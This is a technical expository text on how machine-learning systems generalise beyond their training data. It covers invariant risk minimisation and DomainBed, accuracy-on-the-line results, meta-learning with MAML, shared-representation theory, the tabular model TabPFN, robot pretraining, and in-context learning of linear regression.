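Developers often do not know in which environment their system will be used. In domain generalisation, they train it on several environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and hope that patterns common to all of them will also hold in a new one. Plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the total error over all the training environments, so it uses any pattern that lowers this total. These patterns include spurious correlations, which help on the training data but do not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels any animal on grass a cow.

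Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, tries to exclude such patterns. It divides the system into a part φ that extracts features from the input and a part *w* that turns these features into an answer. It then requires the same *w* to be the best possible one in every environment *e*:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot \circ \phi) \text{ for every } e$$

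A common test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. The best classifier using only colour would be 90% confident in the first environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single *w* is best in both, and φ has to discard colour. φ can keep the digit's shape, because shape has the same relation to the answer in both environments. If colour were 90% reliable in both, φ could keep it too, so the method works only if the reliability of such clues differs between the training environments.

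In the hardest Colored MNIST environment, the link between colour and answer reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods do poorly there but stay accurate in the environments where colour helps.

IRM did no better than plain training in a broad comparison by two of its inventors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare IRM and seven other methods with plain training. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time keeping one environment for the test. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. No alternative beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures they used to choose each method's settings. They attributed plain training's strong results to a larger network, careful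 tuning and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or recolouring them), and allowed that similar techniques might improve some of the competing methods.

The choice of settings mattered most on Colored MNIST. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on spare data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy in the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM did better than plain training only when they chose settings using answers from the test environment, which a learner facing a new environment does not have.

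Other methods make the features from different environments look alike, which reduces the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. But this can discard information that a good rule needs, and so raise λ, the best joint error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which λ was much higher with features from such a method than with features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

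Recent results confirm the DomainBed finding for IRM, but less clearly for newer methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports scores of 83.8% for plain training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method. On sketches, however, that method scored 76.7%, no better than plain training's 77.1%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still interprets DomainBed as showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent testing.

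Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that plain training often performs best because popular benchmarks lack the shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. If the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass, a classifier that relies on grass can still recognise them. Their argument weakens DomainBed's average as evidence against invariance methods. It does not explain IRM's weakness on Colored MNIST, where the correlation does reverse and IRM still needed answers from the test environment.

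### Accuracy on the line

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also noticed that standard techniques for improving accuracy on familiar data worked very well on new environments. To study this relationship, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on data from the training source and on data from a different one. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, accuracy on data from the training source explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

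The line appears when both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve and so spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. For example, if every model drops by 0.5 on this scale, one with 95% accuracy on familiar data has about 87% on new data, and one with 99% has about 97%, so the better model stays ahead. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

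This is much more regular than the bound would suggest, since an upper limit allows almost any pattern below it. But fitting the line requires solved examples from the target. Without them, a developer can at most expect the better of two models to remain better on the target. The classification experiments also kept the task fixed, so they give no evidence about what happens when the rule changes.

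Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In a medical dataset, models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

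Averages can also hide failures. If a better model gains 10 points on 80% of the new examples and loses 20 points on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 4 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets and found some in which the usual relationship broke down. In their preprint, they called the line "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the conference abstract they say only that it can be one. Such a search might find some exceptions by chance, so it matters that the examples within these subsets also resemble one another in content.

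Developers have methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without the correct answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on datasets whose subgroups involve strong spurious correlations, where a warning of poor accuracy would be most useful.

### When the training data are most of the internet

Testing a model on out-of-distribution data requires knowing what it was trained on. Even the 2020 DomainBed experiments did not fully control this, because they mostly started from networks already trained on other images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation does not address such pre-training, which may leak information about the test environment.

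The problem is much larger for models trained on the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may include the test domain. A model that recognises sketches after further training on photographs may have seen many sketches in its original training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in standard benchmarks were not well separated. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned images on the web, does well on these benchmarks without further training. One possible explanation is that its training data included images from the test domains.

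In the position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that foundation models face shifts that differ in kind from those in earlier research. These models are trained in several stages on different data, which outsiders can often observe only in part, and users bring tasks that no one could list in advance. Several shifts can also occur at once, as when a clinician asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients.

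They therefore define OOD separately for each stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely, in some specified sense, under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from the first stage, training on a large body of text, but unfamiliar from the later stage, training to follow instructions. If the model fails, it may have misinterpreted the request despite having the necessary knowledge.

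The definition helps locate a failure but is hard to apply. Almost any long paragraph has a tiny probability of appearing word for word, even if its subject and style are ordinary, so testers have to specify in what respect an input is unlikely. When the training data are secret, they also have to rely on indirect evidence, using events from after training, private puzzles or languages with very little text online.

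Wang, Liu and colleagues also argue that adjusting a model has limits. An update can add only information contained in its data, so unlabelled inputs alone cannot teach a model about an event that happened after its training. They give exact calculation with very long numbers as a second example of these limits. They propose a system that diagnoses the kind of shift, chooses a response such as looking up a document, using a calculator or asking a person, and checks the result. They concede that such systems can fail in new ways, and they call their proposition that outside resources extend what a system can do "tautological by design".

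Their case for a difference in kind is stronger for measurement than for theory. If no available rule works for both old and new data, λ is large, whether the system is a spam filter or a foundation model. But applying the bound requires a known source and a specified target, which developers of foundation models often lack. The limit they describe on adjusting models also leaves open how much a model could learn from a few solved examples, because they consider mainly unlabelled inputs from the target. Their remedy requires a system to recognise that an input is unfamiliar, which they acknowledge is much harder when the training data are only partly observable.

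## Learning from many other tasks first

A learner can identify the true rule from three examples even if it gives that rule a prior probability of only 1%, and it can get that prior from experience with other tasks. For example, if a solver has practised on 1,000 grid puzzles, and the rule in ten of them was to fill the grid with the colour of a single cell, it could reasonably give that rule a probability of about 1% when it starts the next puzzle.

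A neural network stores what it learned from other tasks in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of rules and probabilities. For a new task, researchers have tried training the network further from these weights, keeping some of them fixed as a source of ready-made features, and having the network read the task's examples and answer without changing its weights.

### Training a network to adapt quickly

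Meta-learning, or learning to learn, works on two levels. On the inner level, a learner adapts to one task using a few examples. On the outer level, a training procedure changes what the learner starts with so that it adapts better on average over many tasks. The outer level uses whole tasks the way ordinary training uses single examples.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Write θ for the starting weights and *L*ᵢ for the error on task *i*. MAML draws a batch of tasks and takes a step of size α on each one, using only a few examples:

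$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

This is the inner step. MAML then measures the error of each adapted network on other examples of the same task, and moves the shared starting weights so as to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

This is the outer step, with its own step size β. The algorithm then discards the adapted weights and repeats the procedure with new training tasks. After training, a new task requires only the inner step.

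Because the outer step measures the error after adaptation, it can lead to a very different starting point from ordinary training. Consider a model with a single weight θ and two tasks. The error on task A is θ²/2, so its best weight is 0. The error on task B is 9(θ − 10)²/2, so its best weight is 10, and the error at a given distance from the best weight is nine times as large as on task A. With α = 0.1, one inner step covers a tenth of the distance to the best weight on task A and nine tenths on task B.

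| Method | Starting weight | Total error before the inner step | Total error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both tasks | 9 | 45 | 32.85 |
| MAML | 1 | 365 | 4.05 |
| MAML without second derivatives | 5 | 125 | 11.25 |

Ordinary training settles near the best weight for task B, because errors in the weight raise the loss more on that task. MAML settles near the best weight for task A, because a single gradient step nearly solves task B from any starting weight. MAML's starting point therefore performs much worse than the ordinary one before adaptation, but much better after it.

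The last row shows a simplified version that ignores how the starting weight affects the size of the inner step. It does noticeably worse here, but Finn and colleagues found that it performed almost as well as the full version on real images and ran about a third faster. They suggest this is because the networks they used are nearly linear over short distances, so the second derivatives are close to zero.

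In their simplest experiment, each task was to predict the height of a sine wave at a given position, and the waves differed in amplitude and phase. After training on many waves, the network could fit a new one from five points, even when all five lay in one half of the range, so it must have learned that the curves repeat. A network with ordinary training on the same waves failed at this. Different waves have different heights at the same position, and that network had no information about which wave each point came from, so its training examples contradicted each other.

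Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, where the network had to tell apart five kinds of object it had not seen in training. With one photograph of each kind, it was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% for ordinary training followed by fine-tuning and 20% for guessing. With five photographs of each kind, MAML was right 63.1% of the time and fine-tuning 49.8%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, MAML distinguished 20 new characters with 95.8% accuracy after seeing one drawing of each.

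These were new tasks from a known family. Finn and colleagues split the Omniglot characters without regard to alphabet, so a test character could come from an alphabet the network had already trained on. MAML's training objective also assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. If they don't, there is no particular reason to expect the starting point it finds to be a good one for them.

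### What a shared representation saves

Later experiments suggested that MAML works largely because it learns a good representation (useful features of the input), as Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. They calculated how many examples such a representation can save.

Suppose a chemist wants to predict a molecule's toxicity from *d* = 1,000 measurements, but has toxicity results for only 50 molecules. She also has data on 100 other properties, such as solubility, with 1,000 molecules for each. If toxicity and the other properties all depend on the same ten combinations of the measurements, a learner can find them from the data on the other properties. It then needs the toxicity data only to work out how much each combination affects toxicity.

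In the simplest version of the theory, the answer *y* for an input *x* on task *t* is

$$y = w_t^\top B^\top x + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix *B*, shared by all tasks, turns the *d* measurements into *k* features, and *w*ₜ holds the *k* weights of task *t*. The learner first fits *B* and all the source weights together by minimising the total squared error on the source tasks. It then keeps *B* fixed and fits *k* new weights to the target examples.

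With *T* source tasks of *n*₁ examples each and *n*₂ target examples, Du and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}.$$

Excess error is the error beyond the unavoidable noise, measured here in multiples of the noise variance. The formula omits constants and logarithms. Each term is the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples that help determine them. *B* contains *dk* numbers, which all *n*₁*T* source examples help determine. The target task adds only *k* numbers, which the learner must estimate from the *n*₂ target examples.

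For the chemist, the first term is (1,000 × 10)/(1,000 × 100) = 0.1 and the second is 10/50 = 0.2, for a total of 0.3. A learner that used only the toxicity data would have 1,000 unknowns and 50 examples, and the corresponding formula *d*/*n*₂ gives 20. A figure this high means that learning has failed, because infinitely many settings of the 1,000 weights fit the 50 examples perfectly. To reach 0.3 without the other tasks, she would need about 3,300 toxicity tests.

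| Change to the example | Error from the shared features | Error from the target weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 source tasks instead of 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 source tasks instead of 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 500 target examples instead of 50 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 20 shared features instead of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

More source tasks can't bring the total below 0.2, because only toxicity tests show how toxicity depends on the ten features.

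The theorem also requires *n*₂ to be well above *k*. An ARC puzzle with three demonstrations would meet this condition only if its rule had hardly any unknowns left once the solver knew the shared features. The theorem requires *n*₁ to be well above *d* too, so that each source task has enough data for a learner to master it separately. The chemist's 1,000 molecules per property are borderline. The result therefore describes transfer from data-rich tasks to a data-poor one, as in Ngo's argument. It does not cover a learner that has seen hundreds of puzzles with three demonstrations each.

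### What the source tasks have to cover

Source data help only if the source tasks use the features that the target needs. If toxicity depends on whether a molecule contains a metal but none of the 100 properties does, nothing in training makes the learner keep that information. More data on the same properties will not help.

Du and colleagues state the condition in terms of the matrix *W* whose columns are the weights of the source tasks:

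$$\sigma_k^2(W) \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{T}{k}$$

Here σₖ is the smallest of the matrix's *k* singular values, and σₖ² measures how much the source tasks together use the direction they use least. A direction can be one feature or a mixture of several. If each task's weight vector has length one and 100 tasks are spread evenly over ten directions, σₖ² is 10. If 99 of the tasks use only nine directions and a single task uses the tenth, σₖ² is 1, and most of the learner's information about the tenth direction comes from that task's 1,000 examples. If no task uses the tenth direction, σₖ² is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

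The inputs also need coverage, meaning that the source molecules must vary in every way the target molecules do. A number *c* measures how well they meet this condition. The first term of the bound is divided by *c*, so with *c* = 0.1 the chemist's error from the shared features would be 1.0 instead of 0.1.

The total of 0.3 is also an average over targets that use the ten features in different mixtures, with no mixture strongly favoured. The guarantee for a single target is weaker, because that target might depend mostly on the feature the learner knows least well. With the chemist's numbers, it is about 1.3, still far below 20.

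Source tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the target can still miss something the target needs. Suppose one task in a hundred depends on metals. A random set of 100 tasks then has a 37% chance of including none of them, however many molecules the chemist tests for each property. Earlier error bounds assumed only that tasks were random draws, and they improved with more tasks but not with more examples per task. Du and colleagues got a better result by assuming directly that the source tasks cover what the target needs.

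A developer usually can't check that assumption in advance, because the target task's weights are unknown. The theorem also assumes that a small shared representation exists. This resembles Ben-David and colleagues' requirement that λ, the best joint error, be small, except that here the tasks share features and can still have different rules.

A prior learned from other tasks can be as narrow as a built-in one if those tasks share the features that matter for the target task. For example, a model that has learned ten combinations of chemical measurements from other tasks could learn to predict toxicity from a few examples, even if those combinations are useless outside chemistry.

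### Practising on invented tables

Developers can also invent the source tasks. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this for tables, where the task is to predict one column from the others, such as a diagnosis from test results. Small tables are common. On the data-sharing site OpenML, 76% of datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows. Columns also mean different things in different tables, so it is not obvious what a model could learn from one table that would help with another.

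Their model, TabPFN, trained on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program chooses the number of rows and columns and draws a random network of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the network's starting points and passes them along the links. Each link transforms the numbers, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise. The program picks some points in the network as input columns and one as the column to predict. It also distorts some values and removes others, because real tables are messy.

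Each of TabPFN's training examples is a whole table with some of the answers hidden, and the network learns to predict them. Given a real table in which only some rows are solved, it predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without changing its weights. Like MAML, TabPFN learns at two levels, but it adapts to each new table through a computation it learned in training, where MAML uses gradient descent.

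This training approximates Bayesian prediction. If *D* stands for the solved rows, *x* for a new row and *h* for a possible way of generating the table, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D).$$

Each way of generating the table contributes a prediction, weighted by the probability that the table was generated that way, given the solved rows. The prior over *h* is how often the program generates each kind of table, so the developers choose the prior when they write the program.

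Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets and 28 in which the answer was a number, none with more than 10,000 rows. They trained the competing methods separately on each dataset. The strongest was usually CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Scores were scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and 0.952 after tuning, compared with 0.752 and 0.822 for CatBoost. TabPFN also did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the best competing methods did with four hours of tuning.

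The scaling makes the lead hard to interpret, because a gap of 0.1 could be a tiny difference in accuracy on a dataset where all methods do about equally well. CatBoost also won on some datasets. Still, the result is good evidence of transfer, since TabPFN had never trained on a real table, which also makes contamination a less likely explanation than it would be for a model trained on the web.

A more serious qualification is that TabPFN's developers had already seen many real tables and designed the artificial ones to resemble them, so some of the credit for its success belongs to them. A new medical table may be unfamiliar to TabPFN but still be of a kind its developers knew. Success on it may therefore fall short of what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

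TabPFN's later history fits the coverage condition well. The first version, from 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 input columns, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The current version handles a million rows and up to 6,000 columns, and its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that it ranks first on seven benchmarks. Prior Labs also acknowledges in that report that earlier models of this type did worse than well-tuned conventional methods when the test rows came from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. Among other changes to address this, the company made the generator produce more tables with groups. Conventional neural networks, tuned and combined, still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, though on datasets of up to 100,000 rows the new model matches the best competing methods for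 new groups and later periods.

Outside tests also give mixed results. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, another tree method, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart dataset, but both leads are smaller than the reported variation between runs. It scored lower than XGBoost on two collections of intensive-care records, 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792, and both of these gaps are larger than the variation. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reached the conclusion in its title.

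TabPFN complicates the claim that data-poor tasks require general skills. It only fills in a column of a table, so it is a narrow service of the kind Drexler described. Yet the table can be about patients, materials or customers, and TabPFN learned to fill it in without data on any of them. Whether that counts as general depends on whether one judges by the form of the tasks or by their subject matter. TabPFN didn't need broad knowledge of the world, but all its tasks have the same format and the same kind of question.

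### Fewer demonstrations for a new robot task

Robots are a harder test because there are no million-hour datasets of robot movements to download, and simulators don't reproduce the physical world exactly. In behaviour cloning, a common approach, a person operates the robot remotely and a network learns to predict the person's next movement. This typically takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task.

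Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute measured how far training on other tasks reduces that number. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), they trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They collected about 545 of those hours themselves, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public collections. They then fine-tuned the network on one task at a time and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that task. Both used image features from CLIP, so even the single-task network relied partly on other data.

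Robot experiments are noisy, and the team took more care than usual. The people running the real robots did not know which network was in control. They tested the networks in random order from matching starting positions, with 50 attempts per task for each network and condition. The simulated tests usually used 200 attempts.

The most relevant tests used long tasks that were not included in the network's pretraining, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting the brake disc of a bicycle. Overall, the pretrained network did better than the single-task one, both in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, it needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do equally well. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, it used 15% of the demonstrations and beat a single-task network trained on all of them. The team reports that pretraining reduced the data needed by a factor of three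 to five.

More varied pretraining helped most when demonstrations were scarce. The team repeated the simulated experiment with networks pretrained on a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, or on all of them plus the public data. With 15% of the new task's demonstrations, each increase brought a clear improvement. The gains were gradual, with no sign of the thresholds that can appear when transformers train on more and more tasks. The public data came from other laboratories and partly from other types of robot, so some of what the network learned carried over from one robot body to another.

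Pretraining also made the robots more robust, which matters because a robot's small errors can compound and carry it into unfamiliar situations. On 16 simulated tasks that the pretrained network had practised, fine-tuned versions clearly beat the single-task networks on three under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed the lighting, camera positions and surface textures.

Success rates on the long tasks were low for both networks, and the pretrained one had a clearly higher success rate on only two of the five real tasks. When the team gave credit for partly finished work, it led on four of the five. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network did no better overall than the single-task ones, even on tasks it had practised. The team thinks one reason is that it followed instructions poorly. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, fine-tuning made the network worse,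 and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never moved from its starting position.

The experiment also had two problems. A programming error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly, and the team didn't repeat the real-world tests because that would have cost too much. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the correct version would have done about as well under normal conditions and better under changed ones, so the error probably didn't create the advantage. More seriously, the statistics cover variation between attempts but not between training runs. If the team had retrained the same networks from different random starting weights, some of the differences on single tasks might have disappeared.

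Cutting the number of demonstrations by a factor of three to five does not make these tasks few-shot. A new task that would take 300 demonstrations from scratch might take 75 after pretraining. The Toyota team collected 64,262 demonstrations of its own for pretraining, so at 225 fewer per task, it would take about 286 new tasks to make up for that effort. Each new task would also still need its own 75 demonstrations, which is the kind of separate training programme that Patel considers impractical. Other methods may need fewer. Netanyahu (2025), in *Methods for Generalization Under Distribution Shift*, reports that generative models pretrained on a set of base tasks learned new ones, including some on real robots, from only a few examples.

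The tasks in the Toyota study also had a lot in common with the pretraining. The robots had two arms and worked at a table, often with food and kitchen objects, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to very different work. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that recognising a new cup doesn't enable a robot to grip it, and that a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another.

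## Learning from examples in the prompt

TabPFN adapts to a new table by taking its solved rows as input, without any change to its weights. Language models can do something similar with text. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually continue with the French for that word. Researchers call this in-context learning. It suits data-poor tasks because it requires no further training and can work from two or three solved examples.

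When a language model performs a task correctly from examples in its prompt, its success is little evidence that it can learn a new task, because its training text may have contained the same one. Many researchers therefore train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, so that they know exactly which tasks were in each network's training data.

### Linear regression in a prompt

The most common artificial task is linear regression. Each task is a list *w* of hidden weights, one for each of the *D* numbers in an input *x*, and the answer is

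$$y = w^\top x + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose there are two input numbers, no noise, and hidden weights of 2 and −1. The input (1, 0) then has the answer 2, and the input (0, 1) has the answer −1. If a prompt contains these two examples followed by the new input (3, 2), the correct continuation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The first example alone would not be enough, because the second weight could still be any number.

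During training, a program repeatedly picks a task, generates a sequence of examples from it, and has the network predict each answer from the examples before it. After each sequence, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network prompts from new tasks. Anything it learns about a new *w* exists only in the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Nobody specifies how the network should use the examples, so, like TabPFN, it has to learn a method during training.

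### What the network computes

The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads. A head compares each position in the prompt with earlier ones and brings forward information from those that match.

One account of in-context learning is based on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If a prompt pairs "Bak" with 7 and "Tol" with 3, and then repeats "Bak", an induction head produces 7. Copying doesn't help with regression, where the new input does not appear earlier in the prompt.

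Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples share, in 12 language models (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*). When they disabled heads of each type, they found that few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so the copying that induction heads do may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract symbols instead of particular words, and reports that their outputs also work as function vectors.

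Another account treats in-context learning as Bayesian prediction of the kind that TabPFN approximates, with the training tasks as the prior. If training used *M* tasks equally often, the best prediction comes from a weighted average of their hidden weights:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and *j* runs over the examples in the prompt. The worse a training task fits these examples, the less weight it gets. With a noise variance of 0.25, a task with a total squared error of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a total of 2.5.

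On the third account, the network fits a rule to the examples in the prompt, much as a statistics program would. Starting from hidden weights of zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η leads to the prediction

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_j y_j \,\big(x_j^\top x_{\text{new}}\big).$$

Attention can compute a sum like this because it compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers in proportion to the match. In the example above, a step size of 1 gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4, which is correct. One step is enough because the two inputs are at right angles and have length one. Inputs without these properties require more steps, which further layers of the network could carry out. Researchers have worked out transformer weights by hand that carry out such steps. However, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) caution in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence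 of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that more experiments are needed to show that trained transformers match these constructions.

The accounts are partly compatible, since one concerns the network's parts, another its predictions and another its procedure. The Bayesian and fitting accounts coincide in the case of ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large weights. It gives the best Bayesian prediction when the learner's prior is a bell curve over all possible hidden weights. Experiments can therefore test whether a network behaves as if its prior covers only the tasks it trained on or a much wider range.

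### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues ran this test with eight-number inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. They varied the number of training tasks and compared each network with two ideal predictors, ridge regression and a specialist that considers only the training tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the specialist, so it did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on extra sequences from the same tasks made the network more specialised just below that point and more like ridge regression above it. Above that point, it also solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

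This happened even though specialising would have reduced the training error further. The network trained on 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks it trained on each one about 3,900 times and had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The training tasks also didn't need to cover the whole space of possible tasks. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, the turning point only doubled, whereas the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with input length.

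*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the turning point as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A specialist's list gets longer with every training task, while a general fitting procedure stays the same size. The paper's model of this trade-off has three adjustable numbers and predicts a transformer's outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without access to its weights.

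It also explains why a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks may first solve new tasks and then lose that ability as training continues. The time before this happens grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for a model of text, with the general solution first and the specialised one later. By contrast, in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks falls throughout training if there are enough training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer, the turning point didn't move, but this doesn't rule out a later change.

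The new tasks in these experiments were also similar to the training tasks. Both were drawn from the same normal distribution, so a network trained on tens of thousands of tasks only had to interpolate between them.

### Tasks outside the training range

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested networks on tasks outside the training range. They used ten hidden weights and 50 examples per prompt, and gave every *w* the same length, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all came from a cap, which is the set of points within some angle, the half-angle, of a fixed centre. A half-angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it. They trained 12 networks, one for each half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on tasks from narrow bands at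 every distance from the centre.

When the cap's half-angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including the side opposite the cap's centre. With noise in the answers, this change came at about 135°.

These angles include more of the sphere than they may suggest, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator.

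| Half-angle of the cap | Share of all tasks inside it, ten dimensions | Share inside it, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 78% | 63% |
| 120° | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 99% | 85% |

A ten-dimensional network therefore had to train on a range containing about 94% of all tasks before it could solve the other 6%. This large share makes the result seem less impressive but doesn't fully explain it, because in three dimensions the change also came at about 120°, where a quarter of the tasks lie outside the cap. In both cases the most distant task is 60° from the nearest training task, so the network has to do more than fill small gaps.

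The ideal specialist could not have done this. Tasks outside the cap have a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule that probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. At best, the specialist can settle on the training task closest to the true one. If two tasks are at an angle θ, using one in place of the other gives an average squared error of 2 − 2 cos θ. For a 120° cap and a test task 175° from its centre, the closest training task is 55° away, which gives an error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

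The trained networks did much better than this, so they were not ideal specialists. They generalised because training had not led them to the best solution for their training tasks. Even networks trained on 45° caps beat the specialist on tasks far outside their training range, although they did not solve those tasks well.

Specialising has benefits inside the cap. A network trained only on tasks within 15° of the centre can guess the centre before it gets any examples, with an average squared error of at most 0.07. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that best fit the examples, with no prior preference among them, so it needs ten examples to determine ten hidden weights. Goddard and colleagues found that the specialised networks beat least squares on short prompts, while those trained on caps above 120° performed much like it. With long prompts, the 15° network did worse than least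 squares even on tasks from its own cap.

So the specialised networks learned better from a few examples, as long as the task came from their range. This is relevant to the claim that data-poor tasks require general skills, because in this setting a network that could handle every task needed more examples for each one. It lacked the narrow prior that made a few examples sufficient.

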